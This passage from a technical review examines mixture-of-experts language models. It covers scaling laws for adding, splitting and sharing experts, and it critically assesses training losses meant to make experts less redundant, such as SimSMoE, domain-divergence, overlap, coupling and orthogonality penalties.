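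The paper's theory explains both outcomes for a transformer with a single layer. To memorise $n$ arbitrary labelled sequences with a hidden size of $m$, an MoE model with $K$ experts needs roughly

$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

active parameters and $n + Km$ in total, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With a million sequences, $m = 100$ and $K = 100$, that is 20,000 active parameters out of about a million. A dense model needs about a million too, and uses all of them every time.

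In a simpler version of the route problem, the model decides whether a path of exactly two links joins two points. The hidden state must be wide enough to carry the necessary information about the network from attention to the experts. If it is too narrow, no number of experts can solve the problem, because the information is lost before it reaches them. An MoE model with many experts has a narrower hidden state than a dense model with the same total parameters, so it can fail where the dense model succeeds, even if every expert computes something completely different from the rest.

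Jelassi and colleagues also trained ordinary language models on about 65 billion tokens. On questions about world knowledge, models with the same total parameters scored about the same, regardless of how many were active. On commonsense and mathematics tests, MoE models did worse than dense models with the same total parameters. The two kinds of task overlap somewhat, because the commonsense tests included science questions that depend partly on memory. The training text included the tests' training sets.

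So an MoE model that does worse in mathematics than a dense model of the same total size doesn't necessarily have redundant experts. It may be limited by its number of active parameters or the width of its hidden state.

### Adding experts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one to more than 280 runs with up to 5 billion total parameters. The models used full-sized experts and ran one per token. The law is

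$$L = \frac{p}{N_{act}^{\,q}} + \frac{r}{D^{\,s}} + c,$$

where $N_{act}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, the second comes from limited training text, and $c$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The values of $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ change with the number of experts, through a transformation that can level off when there are very many.

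For a fixed compute budget, adding experts always lowered the predicted loss, as long as the active part of the model shrank and the training text grew. For a budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

MoE models can outperform dense models with the same total number of parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters to MoE models of the same total size with two and four experts, all trained with equal compute. The MoE models reached a lower loss over a range of compute budgets. The two- and four-expert models use 36 and 61 percent less arithmetic per token, so they can train on more text with the same compute.

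With a larger training budget or less memory, the dense model can perform better. For a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the law predicts that the best number of experts is 16 at a budget of $10^{21}$ operations, four at $10^{22}$ and one, meaning a dense model, at $10^{23}$. A utilisation figure based on loss therefore changes with the training budget. It could even exceed 100 percent, which would be impossible if it measured the share of experts that were distinct.

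Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the third kind of capacity, compute saved. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and increased the number of experts until only 0.8 percent of them ran on each token. The loss fell with each increase.

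Their fitted law gives the leverage in terms of $A$, the share of experts that run on each token. For a budget of $10^{22}$ operations and small experts of about the best size, it reduces to

$$\text{leverage} \approx (A + 0.0163)^{-0.65}.$$

(Base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for expert size reproduce the paper's prediction of just over 7 at $A = 3.1$ percent.) The constant 0.0163 makes returns diminish, because once $A$ is below 1.6 percent, the constant is larger than $A$ and adding experts changes the sum very little.

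| Share of experts that run | Predicted leverage | Gain from doubling the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 5.2 | – |
| 1 in 32 | 7.2 | 39% |
| 1 in 64 | 9.4 | 30% |
| 1 in 128 | 11.2 | 20% |
| 1 in 256 | 12.6 | 12% |

Leverage can't exceed about 14.5 at this budget, however many experts the model has. Doubling the number of experts also doubles the memory they need. The whole table is an extrapolation, because the law is based on runs with budgets of at most $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

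Compute savings are a weak test for redundancy. If a model ran one in 32 experts and every expert had one exact duplicate, it would behave roughly like a model that runs one in 16. It would lose half of its expert capacity, but by the same formula its leverage would fall only from 7.2 to 5.2.

Tian, Chen and colleagues tested the prediction with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. After a trillion tokens of training, its loss was within 0.01 of a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model's, and it averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. It used about a seventh of the compute.

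Measured by total parameters, Ling-mini-beta looks much less efficient. It needed 17.5 billion stored parameters to match a dense model with 6.1 billion, a ratio of 35 percent. The ratio is 43 percent for DeepSeekMoE-16B, which Tian, Chen and colleagues describe as comparable to a 7-billion-parameter dense model, and it was 77 percent in the synthetic biographies. The gap needn't mean that two thirds of Ling-mini-beta's experts are redundant, because loss and general benchmarks also depend on active parameters, and Ling-mini-beta has far fewer of those than the dense model. Its individual scores only partly fit this explanation. It did better than the dense model on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (53.1 against 51.1), and on a set of competition mathematics problems (29.8 against 23.7), but much worse on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

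### Smaller experts and shared experts

Splitting experts into smaller ones also helps only up to a point. Tian, Chen and colleagues made experts smaller and more numerous while keeping the compute and the share of active experts constant. The loss fell and then rose, and the best expert width was between a quarter and a sixth of the hidden size. When they let the load become less balanced, larger experts did best, so part of the limit on splitting comes from the router's difficulty in spreading tokens over many small experts.

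They also replaced some of the active routed experts with shared ones. Loss was lowest with a small shared portion and usually higher with none. The best portion was about a sixth of the active experts in small training runs and a twelfth in large ones, for which they recommend a single shared expert.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, include shared experts in their scaling law. They fitted it to runs with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and tested it on models with up to 9 billion. They varied five quantities in 446 runs: training tokens, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts and the shared proportion of those experts. Loss first fell and then rose as each of the last three increased.

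The law predicts the lowest loss with about seven active experts, one or two of them shared (13 to 31 percent). Models without a shared expert did clearly worse. This conflicts with the 2026 experiments, in which the advantage of shared experts shrank or disappeared when eight or ten experts ran on each token. In the 2025 runs, small changes in the shared proportion near the best value also made little difference.

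The result for active parameters seems to contradict Tian, Chen and colleagues, who found that running a smaller share of experts was always better. They held the arithmetic per token constant and let the total size grow, whereas Zhao, Fu and colleagues held the total size constant and changed how much of it ran. Leaving out the number of active experts and the shared proportion, their law is

$$L = R(N, D) + c\,N_a^{-\alpha} + h\,\frac{N_a}{N},$$

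where $N$ is the total and $N_a$ the active number of parameters. $R(N, D)$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $N_a$, and it falls as the total size and the number of training tokens $D$ grow. Raising $N_a$ shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best active share,

$$\frac{N_a}{N} = \left(\frac{\alpha c}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}} N^{-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}},$$

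which falls as the model grows. With the full law, the best share is 43 percent for a model with 20 billion parameters and 20 percent for one with a trillion. Many current models run far less than that because they trade some loss for cheaper computation, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues recommend 5 to 9 percent once cost matters.

On the other side of the optimum, loss rose because the router had fewer combinations of experts to choose from, not because experts were duplicated. At a fixed total size, activating more parameters meant using fewer, larger experts.

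### Diminishing returns without duplicates

Several things besides redundancy would flatten the curves, so the flattening alone does not show that additional experts mostly repeat what others already do.

Each added expert can help less even without redundancy, because the knowledge left to store is needed less often. Suppose that every expert stores different facts, and that text needs the facts in expert $j$ only $1/j$ as often as those in expert 1. The total benefit of $N$ experts is then $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N$. Going from 8 to 16 experts adds 0.66, or 0.083 per new expert, while going from 16 to 32 adds 0.68, or 0.042 per new expert. The average benefit of a new expert roughly halves with each doubling.

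Dense models, which have no experts, show the same diminishing returns. In Li's data, a dense model gains about 15 points each time its size grows tenfold, so going from 10 to 100 billion parameters brings about the same gain as going from 1 to 10 billion, but takes ten times as many additional parameters.

Adding experts also reduces how much training each one gets. In Ling-mini-beta, 12 of 384 routed experts run on each token, so each is trained on about 31 billion of the trillion training tokens. Doubling the number of experts would cut this to 16 billion. In the biography experiments, the shortfall against dense models was larger when training was shorter.

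The number of active parameters also limits how much extra experts can lower the loss. In the law that Zhao, Fu and colleagues fitted, adding inactive experts increases $N$ but leaves the term $c/N_a^{\alpha}$ unchanged, so the loss levels off even when each new expert is as useful as the formula allows. This plateau follows from the formula they chose, though it agrees with the finding of Jelassi and colleagues that reasoning depends more on active parameters.

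None of the three laws has a term for how similar the experts are. If the models used to fit them had redundant experts, the fitted constants would already include the effect, and the laws could not separate it from other causes. Small losses of capacity would be hard to detect in any case. One dead layer wasted about 3 percent of the parameters in the model with 768 experts per layer. By Li's fit, losing that share of a model's parameters would lower its factual score by about 0.2 points.

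## Training methods meant to make experts differ

If duplicate experts waste capacity, a model whose training discourages duplication should predict text better than an otherwise identical one. Several groups have tried such training since 2024. Most add a penalty to the training loss. Dai and colleagues instead changed the layer itself in DeepSeekMoE, and Jin and colleagues used a temporary auxiliary loss to keep early experts useful, not to make them distinct. Nearly all the groups report gains, but these are mostly small, and some probably come from something other than greater differences between experts.

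### Penalising similar outputs

SimSMoE, the 2024 method of Do and colleagues, penalises pairs of experts that look like duplicates. During training, the algorithm counts the tokens that two experts have in common. When the count passes a threshold, it measures the CKA between their outputs. If the CKA also passes a threshold (0.5 is the suggested starting value), the loss becomes

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha L_{balance} + \beta\,\mathrm{CKA}(E_i, E_j).$$

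The first threshold saves computation, since a layer with 64 experts has 2,016 pairs. It also has some empirical support, because pairs that shared more tokens had more similar outputs.

CKA is unreliable for long output vectors and few tokens, so Do and colleagues use a small extra network to shorten the outputs to about as many numbers as there are experts. If training adjusts that network too, the CKA can fall while the experts barely change. The paper's direct evidence that experts came to differ is a pair of heat maps of the difference between two experts' outputs, one with the penalty and one without.

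The main tests used models with 28 million to 134 million parameters, in three layouts and with three routers, including X-MoE. They measured bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next character. The penalty lowered this number in all 18 comparisons, by 0.01 in 11 of them and by 0.02 or 0.03 in the rest. An English token has about four characters, so even a 0.01 improvement corresponds to roughly 3 percent lower perplexity per token. But the scores have only two decimals and the paper gives no spread across random seeds, so any single improvement of 0.01 could be rounding or chance, and the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than their size.

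The gain was much larger in a model with 3.9 million parameters, where the score fell from 1.69 to between 1.54 and 1.58. In that model, a CKA threshold of 0.9, which penalises only near-copies, worked about as well as a threshold of 0.1 (1.55 against 1.54). Penalising less similar pairs therefore brought little further benefit, unless nearly every pair was above 0.9 and both thresholds penalised almost the same pairs.

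Do and colleagues also state that SimSMoE can't do worse than ordinary training, since the penalty disappears once experts are dissimilar. This doesn't follow, because while the penalty is active, it can move the weights away from the values that predict text best, a trade-off the paper acknowledges.

### Sending different domains to different experts

A load-balancing loss is satisfied if English and Chinese text use exactly the same experts in the same proportions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, add a loss that pushes the two apart. It uses labels for the source or topic of each training text. For each domain $j$ in a batch, the method averages the router's probabilities over the domain's texts, which gives one distribution $\bar p_j$ over the experts. The loss is the average over all pairs of domains of

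$$-\log\big(D_{JS}(\bar p_j, \bar p_k) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and $\epsilon$ is about $10^{-8}$.

Suppose a layer has four experts, and the average probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for English and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) for Chinese. The midpoint of the two is 0.25 for every expert. The English half of the divergence, with natural logarithms, is

$$0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.25} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.106.$$

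The Chinese half is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.106 and the loss is 2.24. Other routings give other values:

| English | Chinese | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 18.4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.106 | 2.24 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.368 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.37 |

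With equal amounts of English and Chinese text, every expert's average probability is 0.25 in all four rows, so the load-balancing loss is the same in each. The logarithm makes the push strongest when the two domains use nearly the same experts. The logarithm's slope is about 9 in the second row and 1.4 in the last.

Li, Chen and colleagues describe this as a reallocation of routing diversity. They show that the total variety in the router's choices is exactly the sum of the variety between domains and the variety within them. If the router sent each token in the example to a single expert with certainty and the load were even, the total would be 1.386. All of it would lie within domains in the first row, while half would lie between domains in the last row.

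The loss depends only on the router's probabilities, so experts 1 and 2 in the last row could be exact copies without changing it. Complete separation could even add redundancy, because a fact needed for both English and Chinese texts would have to be stored twice. The penalty's small weight of 0.0005 still allows some sharing.

The Alibaba team trained scaled-down versions of Qwen3's MoE design on 100 billion tokens of English web text, Chinese web text and mathematics. One labelling scheme had three domains, and the other had 49, with 24 topics in each language and one for mathematics. The table gives the average score on seven multiple-choice tests.

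| Total / active parameters | Balancing loss only | 3 domains | 49 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B / 0.3B | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8B / 0.8B | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15B / 1.5B | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

Li, Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that the gains grow with model size. For 49 domains, however, the gains are 0.78, 0.67 and 1.06 points, which is not a clear trend. The models are also weak. Six of the seven baseline scores for the largest model are between 28 and 35, while guessing would score about 25.

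Half of that model's gain comes from one test, ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 29.83 to 33.56. All scores on this test are multiples of 1/295, so it apparently had 295 questions, and the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the table has no error bars. The language-modelling loss during training is better evidence, and the paper reports it as lower than the baseline's in all configurations.

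To test whether the experts had become less interchangeable, the team shuffled the expert embeddings of one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, shuffling raised perplexity more for the models trained with the new loss, especially in layer 4 with 49 domains. Shuffling would have no effect if all the experts were copies, so the test does measure whether they function differently. But the loss nearly guarantees this result, because shuffling now sends English tokens to experts that trained mostly on other text. A run with randomly assigned domain labels would show whether the domains matter or whether any pressure toward distinct routing helps.

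### Penalising overlap and uncertain routing

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, combine two penalties. The first applies to every pair of experts that run on the same token:

$$R_{sp} = \sum_{e \neq \nu} \cos(z_e, z_\nu)^2.$$

Here $z_e$ is the expanded vector inside expert $e$, before $W_{down}$ shrinks it. Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a short proof. For a single token, the gradient on an expert's $W_{down}$ is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by $z_e$. The first factor is the same for every active expert, apart from scaling by the gate, so the cosine between two experts' gradients equals the cosine between their $z$ vectors. If the $z$ vectors are perpendicular, the token pushes the two $W_{down}$ matrices in perpendicular directions. A training step sums the gradients of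 many tokens, and the equality need not hold for the sum.

The penalty also depends on the order of an expert's neurons. The two-neuron experts A and B from the discussion of weight similarity both output (9, 1), but A's neurons have the values (9, 1) and B's have the values (1, 9). The cosine between these two sets of values is 18/82, or 0.22, and its square is 0.05. By this measure the experts are almost entirely distinct, although either could replace the other. Training could therefore lower the penalty by storing the same function in different neurons in each expert.

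The second penalty, the coupling loss, is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths from an expert in one layer to an expert in the next. For each expert $e$ in layer $\ell$, it multiplies the router's probability for $e$ by the probabilities of experts in layer $\ell+1$, keeps the $k$ largest products, and adds them up with a minus sign:

$$R_{cp} = -\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e}\sum_{\nu \in \text{top-}k} s_e^{(\ell)}\, s_\nu^{(\ell+1)}.$$

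This formula doesn't reward consistent paths. With four experts per layer, $k=2$, and probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) in one layer and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in the next, every expert $e$ in the first layer has its two largest products with experts 1 and 2 of the next layer. The sums of these two products are 0.35, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07, which add up to 0.70, or 0.4 + 0.3. The first layer's probabilities always add up to 1, so they drop out, leaving only the share of probability that the next layer's router gives to its top $k$ experts.

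As written, the coupling loss penalizes spread-out routing probabilities in every layer but the first. The paper's text describes a sum over active experts only, but that version gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 here and also depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. The code may compute something different, since the paper's cost analysis mentions a table of transitions between experts in neighbouring layers.

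The ablation used a model with 1.1 billion total parameters and 100 million active parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. It also included the z-loss, an older penalty on large router scores. Every run used some form of load balancing, and the table gives perplexity.

| Added losses | Plain MoE | With a shared expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.50 | 12.33 |
| Overlap penalty | 12.44 | 12.29 |
| Coupling loss | 12.33 | 12.22 |
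| Overlap penalty and coupling loss | 12.27 | 12.16 |
| z-loss | 12.33 | 12.07 |
| z-loss and overlap penalty | 12.27 | 12.05 |
| z-loss and coupling loss | 12.21 | 12.00 |
| All three | 12.17 | 11.99 |

The overlap penalty, the only one of the three that acts on what experts compute, helped least. It lowered perplexity by 0.04 to 0.06 in the plain model and by 0.01 to 0.02 in the model with a shared expert that already used the z-loss. Hu and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, so the smaller gain is indistinguishable from noise. The z-loss alone matched the coupling loss in the plain model and beat both new losses combined in the model with a shared expert.

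When Hu and colleagues added the two new losses to the z-loss, perplexity fell by 0.7 to 1.3 percent in models with 0.4, 1.1 and 7 billion total parameters, and the improvement did not clearly shrink as the models grew. A model with 96 experts per layer and the new losses reached a perplexity of 11.93, against 11.94 for one with 112 experts and load balancing alone. By that comparison, the new losses had about the same effect as adding 17 percent more experts, though the advantage would probably have been smaller against a baseline with the z-loss.

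They also fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 38 billion tokens of internal data. Its HumanEval score rose from 92.07 to 95.73 percent, which means it solved six more of the 164 problems, and its weighted MMLU score rose from 76.35 to 77.10.

### Penalties after pretraining

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that load balancing causes experts to overlap. In their account, the balancing loss gives experts tokens that don't suit them, so different experts learn from similar mixtures of tokens. As the experts' outputs become more alike, choosing one over another matters less and the router spreads its weights more evenly, which mixes the tokens further. They expect this to do the most harm in fine-tuning, where the text covers a narrow range and balancing the load forces unsuitable experts to take part. The argument for similarity-preserving routers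 starts from a similar criticism of the balancing loss.

Their remedy keeps the balancing loss and adds two others. The orthogonality loss projects each active expert's output $o_j$ onto the output $o_k$ of every other active expert:

$$L_o = \sum_{\text{tokens}}\sum_{j \neq k} \frac{o_j \cdot o_k}{o_k \cdot o_k}\, o_k.$$

For outputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), the projection of the first onto the second is (0.6, 1.8), with length 1.9. For perpendicular outputs it is zero. The printed formula gives a vector, but a loss must be a single number, so the code presumably uses the vector's length or something similar. A penalty on length would also fall if the outputs merely shrank. Halving both outputs in the example would cut it to 0.95 without changing the angle between them. The squared cosine that Hu and colleagues use doesn't change when the outputs shrink.

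The variance loss rewards gates that differ from token to token:

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(s_{ij} - \bar s_j)^2.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is expert $j$'s gate on token $i$, $\bar s_j$ is the expert's average gate, and $n$ is the number of experts. An expert with a gate of 0.5 on each of two tokens adds nothing to the sum, while an expert with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.32.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight-16B-A3B (from Moonshot AI) on 6,000 examples for each of 11 benchmarks. Compared with four other training methods, theirs scored best in 29 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. An ablation supports their criticism of load balancing, since models fine-tuned with no auxiliary loss beat those with the balancing loss alone. Leaving out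 the balancing loss made the load less even, with MaxVio in DeepSeek-V2-Lite settling at 6.14 instead of 2.48.

The evidence that load balancing makes experts overlap is less clear. The paper reports that two measures of separation were higher with the balancing loss than without it, yet concludes that the loss increases overlap. The first statement is probably a wording error, because the paper's other statements about the same measurements fit the conclusion. Its overlap score is the share of a token's nearest neighbours that went to a different expert, so it measures how tokens are sorted among experts, not what the experts compute.

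The baselines are also weak. DeepSeekMoE scored 28.8 on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, but 15.7 after fine-tuning with the balancing loss. Two of the other three baseline methods also left it below its starting point. Part of the 35.0 that Guo and colleagues report therefore comes from avoiding this damage. Their MMLU scores of 27 to 40 percent are low for these models, and they attribute this to prompts without examples and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. Raising the limit to 2,048 increased the original Moonlight model's score from 34.2 to 45.4, so these scores partly depend on whether an answer fits within the limit.

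Hu and colleagues compared the same two losses with their own, also using LoRA but with different fine-tuning data. The table shows the scores with the balancing loss alone and with Guo and colleagues' losses added.

| Model and test | Guo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, GSM8K | 15.7 → 35.0 | 26.6 → 29.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE, HumanEval | 51.5 → 63.3 | 29.3 → 28.1 |
| DeepSeekMoE, MMLU | 29.3 → 33.4 | 41.4 → 42.9 |
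| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GSM8K | 44.8 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, HumanEval | 40.2 → 43.6 | 31.1 → 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU | 33.2 → 35.6 | 53.6 → 54.7 |

The gains mostly remained but were smaller. Across three models and eight tests, the losses beat ordinary balancing in 18 of 24 cases. But in pretraining they raised perplexity in all 12 comparisons, by 0.16 to 0.35. Hu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and Guo and colleagues had designed their losses for fine-tuning. Still, if redundancy were the main obstacle, a loss that reduces it should help in pretraining too.

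### Changing the router

Other methods separate the experts' router embeddings instead of the experts themselves. A router orthogonality loss penalises the difference between $RR^\top$ and the identity matrix, where the rows of $R$ are the embeddings. The loss is zero when the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which is possible if the layer has no more experts than the hidden state has dimensions.

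Results for penalties on similar embeddings conflict. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* replaces the usual balancing loss with such a penalty and reports reaching the same validation loss about 36 percent faster. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small improvement can save many steps. He and colleagues found that their model trained with a penalty had no better perplexity than the others, and that a few of its experts received a large share of the tokens. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025), the penalty brought only limited gains because most pairs of embeddings were already between 81 and 99 degrees apart, which left little similarity to reduce.

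Different baselines may explain the disagreement. Embeddings were much more alike in the 1-billion-parameter model that used the auxiliary balancing loss than in its counterpart with the balancing bias, so a penalty on their similarity might show its largest gain over the auxiliary loss, which is the baseline for the 36 percent figure. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

*On the Role of Discrete Representation*, a 2024 paper by Do, Pham and colleagues, proposes VQMoE, which matches each hidden state to the nearest of a limited set of learned vectors. That vector determines which expert processes the state. The paper justifies the design partly by claiming that routing confines the layer's output to $N$ dimensions, but this claim is incorrect. S2MoE, a related design, trains on both the original hidden states and copies with random noise added.

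During training, CompeteSMoE selects experts by how strongly they respond to a token instead of by the embeddings, and the router learns to predict the winners of this competition. This ties routing to what the experts compute, but Do and colleagues object that it requires running every expert. In a layer that normally runs eight of 64 experts, a competition takes eight times the usual expert computation.

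### Does more difference make a better model?

The penalties on outputs compare only experts that run on the same token. In the toy layer with four identical experts and one active expert per token, no two experts run together, so both $R_{sp}$ and the orthogonality loss would be zero. With eight of 128 experts active, each token provides a comparison for 28 of 8,128 pairs. These losses seldom or never push apart duplicates that serve different tokens, although such duplicates waste as much storage as those that run together.

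Agreement between active experts isn't always wasteful. If two experts with gates of 0.5 both output the same correction of length 1, the layer adds a correction of length 1. If their outputs have length 1 but are perpendicular, the weighted sum has length 0.71 and points between them. Which is better depends on the correction that would improve the prediction for that token. Tian, Xu and Li found that experts with overlapping inputs could still improve predictions.

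| Method | Largest model | Main gain | Spread across runs | Evidence on difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSMoE | 134M | 0.01–0.03 bits per character | Not given | Heat maps of two experts |
| Divergence between domains | 15B | 1.06 points on seven tests | Not given with the scores | Shuffled routers |
| Overlap and coupling losses | 7B in pretraining | 0.7–1.3% of perplexity beyond the z-loss | Three seeds at 1.1B | Values of the two penalties |
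| Orthogonality and variance losses | 16B, fine-tuning only | Best in 29 of 33 cases | Given | Sorting of tokens |

None of these studies shows, with an independent measure of what experts compute, that models improve as their experts become more different. Where researchers have measured expert similarity and model quality separately, the two are only loosely related. In the models of He and colleagues, the balancing bias left the experts most alike and the router's choices least decisive, but it barely worsened perplexity. Liu and colleagues' orthogonal optimiser did best on one task with infrequent updates, which left the experts more alike. Kim's penalty on weight overlap increased the overlap.

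*ERMoE* (2025) includes a small but clean ablation on image classification. Removing its orthogonality term lowered accuracy only from 96.05 to 95.35 percent and made the load less even. Replacing its cosine-based router with an ordinary learned one lowered accuracy by five points. The paper concludes that orthogonality mostly improves stability. The coupling paper similarly says its own fine-tuning results don't support the claim that "more specialization is always better".

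### Use in large models

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, a family of models that handle text and images, is the clearest case of adoption. The model card for *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, which has 300 billion total and 47 billion active parameters, lists a "router orthogonal loss" among its training techniques. Baidu combined it with separate routing for text and images and a loss that balances the two kinds of token, and says all three are meant to stop one kind of input from hindering the learning of the other. The list doesn't show how much the orthogonal loss contributed.

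Guo and colleagues later tried the ERNIE loss in fine-tuning DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The ERNIE loss and the similarity-preserving router each scored higher than the ordinary balancing loss on three of five tests and lower on two. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with very sparse experts and routing that no longer depends on whether a token comes from text, an image, audio or video. Its abstract doesn't mention the orthogonal loss, though abstracts rarely list every term in a training objective. The routing methods that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 adopted balance load across experts.
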